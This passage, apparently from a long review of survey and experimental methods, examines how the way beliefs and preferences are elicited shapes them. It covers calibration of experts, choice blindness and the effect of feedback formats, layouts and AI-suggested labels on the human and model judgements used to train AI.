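Experimenters could describe how the draw works without giving the chances. When Danz and colleagues did this, 24.5% of answers were wrong across all probabilities, compared with 41.5% with the full details. But people then have to trust a payment rule they do not fully understand. Another option is not to pay for accuracy. Earlier studies usually found that payment improved answers, but in an online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon (*Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*), complex payment rules did not always produce better data than simply asking. Even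 when people answer honestly, stating a belief during an experimental game may change how they then play.

### What expert protocols can correct

Governments and companies sometimes need probabilities for events with too few past cases to estimate from, such as the spread of an invasive fish. They may then ask a panel of experts, using a structured protocol meant to limit the problems described so far. These protocols typically define each quantity precisely, give the experts some practice, and collect their answers privately before any discussion to keep them from copying each other.

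Some protocols also change the question. Instead of asking for a 90% range, the four-step method asks for a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, then asks how confident the expert is that the range contains the truth. The method relies on people being better at judging ranges than at producing them. Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tried it on specialists in public health and ecology. They adjusted the ranges to a common 80% level, and the adjusted ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. The specialists were still overconfident, but much less so than in most earlier work.

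Partition dependence needs a different remedy. An analyst can ask about the same quantity with several lists of outcomes and compare the results, or subtract one answer from another. Suppose an expert believes there is a 30% chance that a river will peak below 2 metres and a 70% chance that it will peak below 3. If she treats each question as having two outcomes and gives a weight of 0.4 to an equal split between them, she will answer 38% and 62%. The difference, 24%, is her implied probability of a peak between 2 and 3 metres. Subtracting cancels the part that came from the equal split and leaves 0.6 times her real belief of 40%. The probabilities of other middle ranges shrink by the same factor, so their ratios to each other are correct. *Interior Additivity* builds on this property.

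Roger Cooke's classical model, used since the 1980s, tests experts by adding calibration questions from their own field to the questions that matter. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them. For each quantity, experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which are the values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. With 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 5th-to-95th percentile ranges. If eight do, the expert is very unlikely to be well calibrated, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 2,400 tests.

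The model scores calibration in roughly this way, though it also counts how many true values fall above and below the median. It gives more weight to experts who are well calibrated and whose ranges are narrow enough to be informative. Experts who score badly may get no weight.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) had data from 49 such studies carried out since 2006. Abigail Colson and Cooke had analysed the first 33 in 2017. The weights came from the calibration questions, so a fair test had to leave some of them out when setting the weights. On those questions, the weighted panels beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that combined calibration with informativeness. The simple average was somewhat better calibrated, but the weighted panels scored higher because their answers were about twice as informative.

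The experts' track records do not seem to be just luck. Cooke and colleagues tested the random expert hypothesis, which holds that experts differ by chance and not in lasting ability. They randomly shuffled answers between the members of each panel and found that the real experts differed from one another far more than the shuffled ones did. This is good evidence that calibration questions identify better judges, but only on questions similar to those in the test. For example, an expert who is well calibrated about last year's river levels may not be well calibrated about a flood that has never happened.

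### Beliefs without an exact number

These corrections assume that a person has a particular probability in mind. Some philosophers and statisticians think many beliefs are imprecise, so a range describes them better than any single number. Someone may be sure that a peace treaty is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, but unable to say whether its chance is 35% or 55%. If she has to give one number and says 45%, some of the precision in her answer comes from the question.

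Suppose she cannot decide whether to bet on the treaty or on a fair coin landing heads. If she thought both had exactly a 50% chance, adding a penny to the prize for the coin should make her prefer the coin. But she may still have no preference, which suggests she was not comparing two equal numbers.

Pamela Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked older Americans about their chances of developing dementia and needing long-term care, and let them say whether they had an exact probability or a range in mind. Nearly half had a range, and almost a third of the rest had rounded their answer. Compared with the more careful answers people gave after further questions, their first numbers tended to be too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones, much as in Enke and Graeber's experiments.

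*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that when people give a range instead of a single probability, the number of outcomes the question suggests still biases both the lower and upper ends.

The philosopher Adam Elga objects that rational people need exact probabilities to bet sensibly. Suppose someone's probability that the treaty will be signed runs from 30% to 70%. One bet costs her $10 if the treaty is signed and pays her $15 if it isn't. She might refuse it because at 70% she would lose $2.50 on average. A second bet pays her $15 if the treaty is signed and costs her $10 if it isn't. She might refuse that too, because at 30% she would lose the same amount on average. But taking both bets would guarantee her $5. Defenders of imprecise beliefs can reply that she should consider the two bets together. Elga's argument is also about how a rational person should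 think, so it doesn't show that real people have exact probabilities.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events into broader categories, similar to the verbal terms that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the finer distinctions contained information, even if some forecasters worked out their numbers only when asked.

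Such a test needs many forecasts. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an October 2005 survey that asked experts how likely bird flu was to begin spreading efficiently between people within three years. The virus did not do so, which counts more against an expert who said 80% than against one who said 10%, but one outcome cannot show that either number was wrong. A few hundred such questions would make clear which expert was the better forecaster.

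## Does answering change what people think afterwards?

Asking people a question can change what they think. Someone who has never thought about giving blood may decide that she ought to once a researcher asks whether she intends to. Her answer is then accurate, but the question helped create the view she reports, and no better wording could recover what she thought before. Roper's double negative caused a different problem. It produced a false record of what Americans believed about the Holocaust, which a clearer question corrected, but it presumably didn't lead anyone to deny the Holocaust.

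A single answer looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure people again later and compare them with others who were never asked the question.

### Asking about intentions

In a study by Patti Williams, Lauren Block and Gavan Fitzsimons, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. In *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) pooled 116 published tests of it and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people doing something from 50% to about 60%.

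Stricter evidence shows a much smaller effect. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 people and found an effect of 0.06, or two to three percentage points. It also found signs that trials with no effect had gone unpublished. Six of the trials were preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide. The average effect in those six was -0.02, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. The largest, with 39,538 people, asked about bowel cancer screening, including whether people would regret missing it, and found no increase in attendance.

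Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, partly because it was 0.07 in the trials with the soundest methods. But preregistration guards against the problem they detected, so the six preregistered trials deserve more weight than six trials normally would. Those six covered behaviours as different as drinking and organ donation, and their results varied a lot, so they don't rule out an effect in some settings.

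Asking people about an activity could change what they do without changing what they think of it. One explanation is that the question reminds them of an attitude they already hold, which makes them more likely to act on it. If so, people who dislike an activity should do it less after being asked about it, and a few studies have found that. But Wood and colleagues found little support across the whole literature for this explanation or its main rivals.

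### Liking what you chose

There is better evidence that choosing something changes how much people like it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household products, choose between two of them, and then rate them all again. The second time, they rated the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions. Choosing one product means giving up whatever was good about the other, and people ease the discomfort by deciding they like the chosen one more. For fifty years, psychologists used versions of this free-choice experiment to study how choices change preferences.

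Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates two posters at 7 out of 10, but her ratings are slightly off, and she really likes one at 8 and the other at 6. She will probably choose the first. When she rates the posters again, her errors are as likely to go up as down, so on average she will give them 8 and 6. The poster she chose has gained a point and the one she rejected has lost a point, though her taste is exactly what it was. If people like her choose the poster they really prefer with probability p, the average gap that opens up is:

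spread = 2 × (2p - 1)

The gap is 2 points if they always choose the poster they prefer, 1.2 points if they do so 80% of the time, and zero if they choose at random.

To see how much this matters in practice, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice. Every student also chose between the prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose before the second ranking, and 1.75 places among those who chose after it. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent effect of choosing was there before the choice. The experiment does not depend on the mathematical theorem behind the criticism. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, argue that the theorem is wrong as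 stated, though a version of it holds in a special case.

Researchers have since found ways round the problem. Some subtract the change in ratings found in people who choose last. Others make sure the choice cannot reflect a preference. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed too briefly to see, but the screen had shown only strings of nonsense letters. People then raised their ratings of the destinations they thought they had chosen, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice.

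*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) pooled four such results and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of mostly uncorrected experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with no sign of publication bias. Choosing seems to change how people rate things, though by less than psychologists had thought.

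It is less clear whether answering changes what people choose later. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, gave 840 people in Britain a series of choices between lotteries with real money at stake. Each person first chose between a lottery and an alternative that was randomly assigned to be clearly better or clearly worse, so almost everyone would reject the lottery in the first case and choose it in the second. They then chose between the same lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People picked the original lottery about as often whether they had earlier chosen it or rejected it. This is a strong test of whether choosing alone is enough to create a preference. But an obvious choice gives people nothing to regret, and dissonance theory predicts the most change after difficult choices.

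How long the change lasts is also uncertain. Sharot and colleagues reported that the effect was still there when people gave new ratings three years later. Izuma and Murayama doubt this because the comparison relied on choices people made three years after the first ratings, which may have reflected their original preferences less reliably.

### Defending an answer you never gave

Researchers can also test an answer's influence by convincing people that they gave a different one. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After the participant pointed to a photograph, the experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table so that the participant could explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter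 used a card trick to pass over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. They noticed no more of the swaps when the two faces looked less alike. Most then explained why they preferred the face in their hand, and some mentioned features that only that face had. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swaps "choice blindness".

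Attractiveness is a matter of taste, and the choice had few consequences. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people judged general principles, and others judged current controversies, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a new set, in which some statements had been reversed. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly opposed email surveillance now appeared to support it strongly.

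The researchers then asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain them. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view at least once. People were more likely to catch a reversal if their original rating was extreme, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

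During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with voters (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). They asked people how they intended to vote and what they thought of 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. While each participant filled in the form, the experimenter secretly completed another that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. This changed about seven answers per person, and the experimenter asked participants to explain about four of them. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them on the other side.

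They also moved towards that side when he asked again how they would vote, by 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points among people whose answers he had left alone. The headline figure of 48% open to changing sides includes people who were undecided from the start. One in ten switched coalitions, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. These were intentions stated minutes after the trick, not votes. In Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions. People there were also less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration.

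Missing a swap doesn't prove that someone's view has changed. She may have forgotten her answer, or trusted what seemed to be her own handwriting. Stronger evidence would be that she still holds the reversed view once the false record is out of sight. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people can come to prefer the option they had rejected, at least seconds later. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people answered questions about a short film, and researchers altered some of the answers. When people who had missed an alteration answered again, 68% of their answers matched the altered version, whereas only 19% of unaltered answers changed. Part of that gap could arise because people who remembered the film poorly were more likely to miss the alteration.

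The best evidence on how long such changes last comes from two experiments on political attitudes that Thomas Strandberg and colleagues published in 2018. Participants corrected only about half of the answers the researchers had altered. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes were still closer to the altered answers than at the start. The shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for the altered view than among those who had only confirmed it. So a false record of someone's opinion can influence that opinion for at least a week, and arguing for the false answer seems to strengthen the effect. Researchers have since tried a similar trick on people who judge AI outputs.

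### Giving reasons and guessing what others will do

Giving reasons can change people's preferences even when nobody tampers with their answers. In 1993 Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose an art print or a humorous poster to take home. Some students first had to write down why they liked or disliked each poster. These students chose humorous posters more often than the others did, and a few weeks later they were less happy with their choice.

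Wilson's explanation is that people focus on the reasons that are easiest to put into words. It is easier to say what is funny about a caption than why a painting is pleasing. The students seem to have talked themselves into preferring a poster that they later liked less. Zaller and Feldman suggested something similar to explain why discussing a question first did not make people's answers steadier. Asking for reasons can therefore make an answer a worse guide to what the person will want later, even though it seems like a way to get a more considered answer.

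Economists have a related worry, that asking players in an experimental game what they expect others to do changes how they play. Most of this work uses games in which each player can keep some money or put it into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. Rachel Croson found in 2000 that people contributed less if they had to guess what the others would give. Simon Gächter and Elke Renner found in 2010 that people contributed more if they were paid for accurate guesses.

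Guessing might make one player notice that she can profit from other people's generosity and remind another that generosity is common, which could explain why the results point in different directions. In a different set of two-player games, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) found that stating beliefs made little difference to how people played. The players often made choices that did not fit their stated beliefs, which may be why stating them had little effect. An experimenter who wants to know both what people believe and how they would normally play can have some people play without stating beliefs and check whether they play differently.

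### People who train AI

Unlike most survey respondents, annotators know that a system will learn from their answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people sometimes override their own judgement to teach the system a norm.

Much of that evidence comes from Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, who published five experiments in 2024 using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People rejected unfair offers more often if they believed that their responses would train an AI to make offers. They gave up money to teach it to be fair, even when they would not benefit from the training.

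The researchers later invited the same people to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues think these people had formed a habit. In the first session, people may have adapted their answers to the purpose of the task, but that purpose no longer applied in the second. It is harder to say whether they had come to care more about fairness or were just repeating what they had done before.

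Training can also change people's answers without changing what they value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had people compare short routes taken by a simulated vehicle. The vehicle gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and lost points for each move. Training people to judge a route by its total points, or by how well the vehicle had made its decisions, shifted their choices towards the rule they had been taught, though the scoring stayed the same. When people had to apply their training to a new task, training in one of the rules no longer had this effect, perhaps because the training had tired them.

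Annotators may also come to see the material differently as they work. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated conversations. Each person labelled 30 conversations, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators kept on average only 65% of the original labels for each technique. They were faster and more confident the second time, and often replaced a broad label with a more specific one.

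Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing competence. Language models trained on the later labels did slightly better at predicting the labels that annotators gave the other conversations. With 30 examples, one model's score rose from 0.521 to 0.536, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the annotators produced both the later labels and those for the other conversations after a session in which the organizers answered questions about the task, so the improvement may reflect shared conventions more than better judgement. The annotators' agreement with one another hardly rose. Some labels must also have changed through ordinary inconsistency, and the study had no group that labelled the 30 conversations twice without the work in between.

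If annotators learn on the job, a low test-retest score may mean that they now understand the task better, rather than that their first answers were careless or that they had no view. In that case, averaging their old and new labels would mix worse labels with better ones.

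## Does the feedback format change the preferences that AI is trained on?

To learn which replies people think are better, AI developers can ask annotators to score each reply on its own or to choose the better of two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested whether the two formats agree, using 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca, an early chatbot. Some annotators scored each reply from 1 to 7 without seeing the other. Others saw both and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three annotators' answers in each format and found that, for 59% of pairs, the reply with the higher score was not the one that people picked.

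| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27% |
| Tie in both formats | 13% |
| Tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45% |
| Opposite winners | 14% |

Most of the conflicts involve a tie, and many of those may be harmless. Annotators gave about 80% of replies one of the three scores above 4, so two replies can easily get the same score even if people who see them together prefer one. Conflicts in which the two formats produced opposite winners are more worrying. They make up about a third of the pairs for which both formats resulted in a winner, compared with the half or so expected from coin flips.

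Some of the 59% disagreement between the formats must be disagreement between people, because 13 annotators gave the scores and another 13 made the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a single annotator's comparisons matched the majority of three others. With half credit when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. By the same rule, agreement between the two formats is 40.6% plus half of 45%, or 63.1%. Changing the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator, so 59% is a poor estimate of how many preferences the format changed. The format may still have had an effect, because combining three people's answers on both sides should have removed some noise and raised agreement.

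The annotators' explanations don't suggest a single cause. In one case, annotators who scored the replies rewarded the denser one, while those who compared them cared more about accuracy. In another, those who compared the replies chose one for its density and found the other dull, while those who scored them marked the dense reply down for not following the instructions. Seeing the replies together may matter as much as whether annotators score or compare them, as it did when people evaluated job candidates in Hsee and colleagues' study. When annotators scored both replies side by side, their scores conflicted with those given to the replies separately for 58% of pairs, although both formats used the same 1-to-7 scale.

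### Testing a model in the format that trained it

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affected the finished model. They had too few human answers for training, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to produce tens of thousands of scores and comparisons. They trained one reward model on the scores and another on the comparisons, excluding ties. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 replies, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points.

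| How people judged the replies | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By scoring them separately | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each reward model beat the other when people judged replies in the format it was trained on. But when people gave scores, the difference was only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 instructions. More clearly, training on comparisons looked twice as good as training on scores when people compared replies, but no better when they scored them. A developer who trains and tests with comparisons could overestimate how much difference users will notice, since users usually see one reply at a time.

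### Changing the answers to suit the algorithm

A reward model also depends on an assumption about how people turn what they want into a choice. Most algorithms assume that people comparing two sequences of actions prefer the one with the higher partial return, which is the total reward collected during the sequence. People might instead prefer the one with less regret, which is how far the decisions in the sequence fall short of the best ones available.

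In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game, players lose one point per move, gain one per coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is six moves away and people compare two three-move clips. In one, the vehicle drives straight towards the goal and collects no coins, and in the other it drives directly away from the goal and collects two.

| Clip | Partial return | Best total still possible | Regret |
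|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | -3 | 44 | 0 |
| Away from the goal, with two coins | -1 | 40 | 4 |

People who judge by partial return will prefer the clip with the coins, while those who judge by regret will prefer the other. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it may infer that they dislike coins. This is a realistic worry, because people with no special training or information gave answers that fitted regret better than partial return.

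Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answered instead of changing the algorithm's assumption. They tried training people in one of the measures, and they tried showing each clip's partial return or regret on the screen. Showing a measure moved people's choices towards it, even though nobody told them to use it. The simplest method was to replace "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" This had a small effect, which was statistically significant only for the question about outcomes, though just nine people answered each version.

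A new question can also have the wrong effect. In another version of the game, tunnels carried the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up. Their answers did not move significantly in that direction, but did move significantly towards regret, which does not account for luck.

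In most of the experiments, an algorithm learned the game's true scoring better from people who had been steered towards its assumption about how people choose. The main exception was people trained to use partial return. Their choices matched the assumption closely, but the algorithm still learned relatively poorly from them, so answers that fit a model's assumptions are not always the most informative.

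Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying reward. This is true almost by design in their game, because they taught everyone the point values and kept them fixed. The claim is harder to apply to chatbots, because annotators have no agreed point values for honesty, warmth or detail. If an annotator works out how much each one matters while she is answering, the question may influence what she decides.

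Even in the game, asking which path someone prefers is different from asking which path shows better decision-making. A person can answer the two questions differently without contradicting herself, just as someone can want self-driving cars to ignore people's sex but save the woman when forced to choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that their measures mostly coincide when people judge a single chatbot reply, so the methods should be more useful for training AI systems that act over many steps.

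### One screen or two

Labels can change even when the wording stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people in the United States whether tweets contained offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. Everyone read the same definitions, and each layout covered the same 3,000 tweets.

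| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

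Annotators applied both labels least often when the questions shared a screen. Someone who has ticked one box may feel finished with the tweet, while separate screens make her consider both questions. The shared screen takes the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common layout in practice. When people went through all their tweets once for each label, they applied a label less often if it came second, perhaps because they were tired.

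Kern and colleagues then trained separate language models on the labels from each layout and tested the models on other tweets, using labels from all five layouts. The models detected offensive language with 77% to 80% accuracy, and the labels from the single screen produced the worst model. Unlike Bansal and colleagues, they did not find that models generally did better when tested on labels from the format they were trained on.

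The models also agreed with each other more than the labels had. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between layouts was 0.48 to 0.60 for the majority hate speech labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. Some of the differences between layouts were probably random errors that training averaged out. Random error is a less likely explanation for the differences in how often people used each label, because those come from about 9,000 judgements per layout.

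It is unclear whether any of these layouts is the right one. Kern and colleagues point out that if every tweet has a correct label, then the layout's effect is an error. But if the layouts are equally legitimate, changing the layout changes what "hate speech" means in the data.

### When the same experts use both formats

Zhao, Lin and colleagues avoided the main weakness of Bansal and colleagues' experiment by having the same people both give scores and make comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. They scored every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brushwork and composition, and compared pairs on the same qualities. The researchers then turned each expert's answers into a ranking.

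The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) than from scores (0.70). Each expert made far more comparisons than scores, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgements. A likely reason is that the experts had only five possible scores for 50 paintings of one type, which hides small differences between paintings. Differences in strictness alone wouldn't explain the gap, because a strict expert and a lenient one can still rank paintings identically.

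When experts agree more, their judgments are more reliable but not necessarily more valid. Seeing two paintings together might draw every expert's attention to the same striking but unimportant difference. Comparisons also can't show whether the preferred painting is excellent or just less bad than the other. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to rank the paintings and scores on which the experts agreed to set the scale. AI developers have a similar reason to collect both comparisons and scores, since the better of two harmful replies may still be unacceptable.

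### Reading a reply and hearing it

Developers of voice assistants often convert written replies into speech and assume that people's preferences will carry over. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested this assumption with pairs of replies to 100 prompts. One group read the replies and another heard them in a synthetic voice, and about nine people in each group rated each reply. The two groups gave the higher average rating to the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

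Noise does not seem to explain all of the disagreement between the groups. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. If the difference between two replies were as reliable as the ratings themselves, and the format had no effect, the groups should have agreed on about 78 prompts. The difference is probably less reliable, because two replies to the same prompt are often close in quality, and the groups agreed more often when both had a clear preference. But Broukhim and colleagues found that the effect of switching to audio varied between prompts more than chance would explain.

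Listeners and readers may have been looking for different things. Longer replies got higher ratings in both formats, but the effect of length was about 40% larger for text, perhaps because readers can see at a glance how long a reply is. When people explained their choices, listeners more often mentioned the user and being helped, while readers more often mentioned detail. Both groups accurately reported what they thought, but they had experienced the replies differently, so readers' preferences may be the wrong ones for training a voice assistant.

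### Reviewing an AI's suggestions

Annotators sometimes review labels suggested by an AI model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects their choices, using excerpts from conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Without suggestions, a majority of the five chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them.

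The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster. They also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. Unaided annotators found people basing decisions on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators who saw suggestions found this in 19.

Accepting a suggestion isn't always a mistake, because people considering 20 labels may overlook one they would agree with if someone pointed it out. But if the suggestions only corrected such oversights, it should matter little which model made them. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, a model made by Meta. Whether people saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, their labels matched that model's with a score of 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. The two models' labels matched each other at only 0.62, so people's labels seem to have depended partly on which model's suggestions they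 saw.

This makes it risky to test a model against labels it suggested, even after people have reviewed them. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided annotators, so the suggestions raised its apparent performance by 0.32. Having five people review each excerpt did not prevent this, because all five saw the same suggestions.

### Do AI judges escape the problem?

Developers now often use AI models to judge replies, for both training and testing. A model's scores can conflict with its comparisons, even though it doesn't get tired and the same model can judge in every format. GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and comparisons conflicted for 58% of the pairs in Bansal and colleagues' data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports widespread conflicts between scores and comparisons in every model tested, especially on harder material. The human annotators in that study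 were often inconsistent too.

Comparisons seem to make AI judges more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of replies, then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering while trying to keep its content the same. The judges switched to the rewritten reply about 35% of the time when they compared the two, but only about 9% of the time when they scored each reply separately.

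Scores might be less affected by these changes only because they are too coarse to reflect them. When two replies followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. So Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one reply broke some of its formatting instructions. At first, both methods usually identified the better reply. When the researchers made the worse reply more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate and scores hardly changed.

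That is good evidence for using scores when a task has clear rules, but weaker evidence for open-ended questions, where a confident or polite tone may be part of what makes a reply good. It is also consistent with the experts' closer agreement when they compared paintings, since judges can agree while giving too much weight to the same superficial feature.

AI judges' answers also depend on how developers set up the task. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt altered both which options models preferred and how well their choices fitted a single ranking. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), Reiter, Kern and colleagues gave Kern and colleagues' 3,000 tweets to seven models, including GPT-5.4. The 12 versions of the task varied whether the model judged offensive language and hate speech together, whether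 it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence.

When a model repeated the same version of the labelling task, its labels typically agreed at 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the version changed, agreement fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53%, depending on the model and the version. A developer who tested reliability by repeating a single version would have missed most of this variation. Asking the model for its confidence didn't solve the problem, because the request raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points on average.

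The models were more sensitive to the format than people were. When the versions that asked for confidence are excluded, the typical variation between versions was 1.4 times as large for the models as for human annotators on offensive language, and 1.9 times as large on hate speech. These ratios are rough because the human and AI versions were not identical. Testing a format on people also doesn't show how it will affect a model. Putting both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by about 6 percentage points, but raised the models' share by almost 3 points.

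## How stable are the human preferences used to train AI, and does instability matter?

Experiments on feedback formats mostly compare different groups of annotators, so they rarely show whether one person would give the same answer twice. Most AI datasets can't show this either, because annotators seldom judge the same reply more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeated or nearly repeated material in two datasets that record who gave each score.

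In PRISM, 1,500 people talked to 21 chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies. Participants began each conversation with their own message and saw replies from up to four chatbots. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which produced a score from 1 to 100. Participants didn't see the scores, so that they wouldn't anchor on the numbers, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the same data. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated chatbot, which gave two replies to each further message.

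The other dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for how harmful they were.

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

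The 15-point threshold was chosen because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. On a bell curve, about 32% of values lie more than one standard deviation from the centre, so a threshold set this way will flag a large minority of pairs in many datasets, even some where annotators are fairly steady.

### Similar is not the same

Both rates also include pairs that a perfectly consistent person could score differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical user messages, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator may have liked one reply more.

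An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, about 55% of 43,933 pairs, apparently at the same similarity threshold. This larger set probably includes many different replies to the same message, since PRISM showed people several at once. If so, much of the 55% reflects people preferring one reply to another, not inconsistency. The paper's statement that a typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of similar pairs seems to have the same problem.

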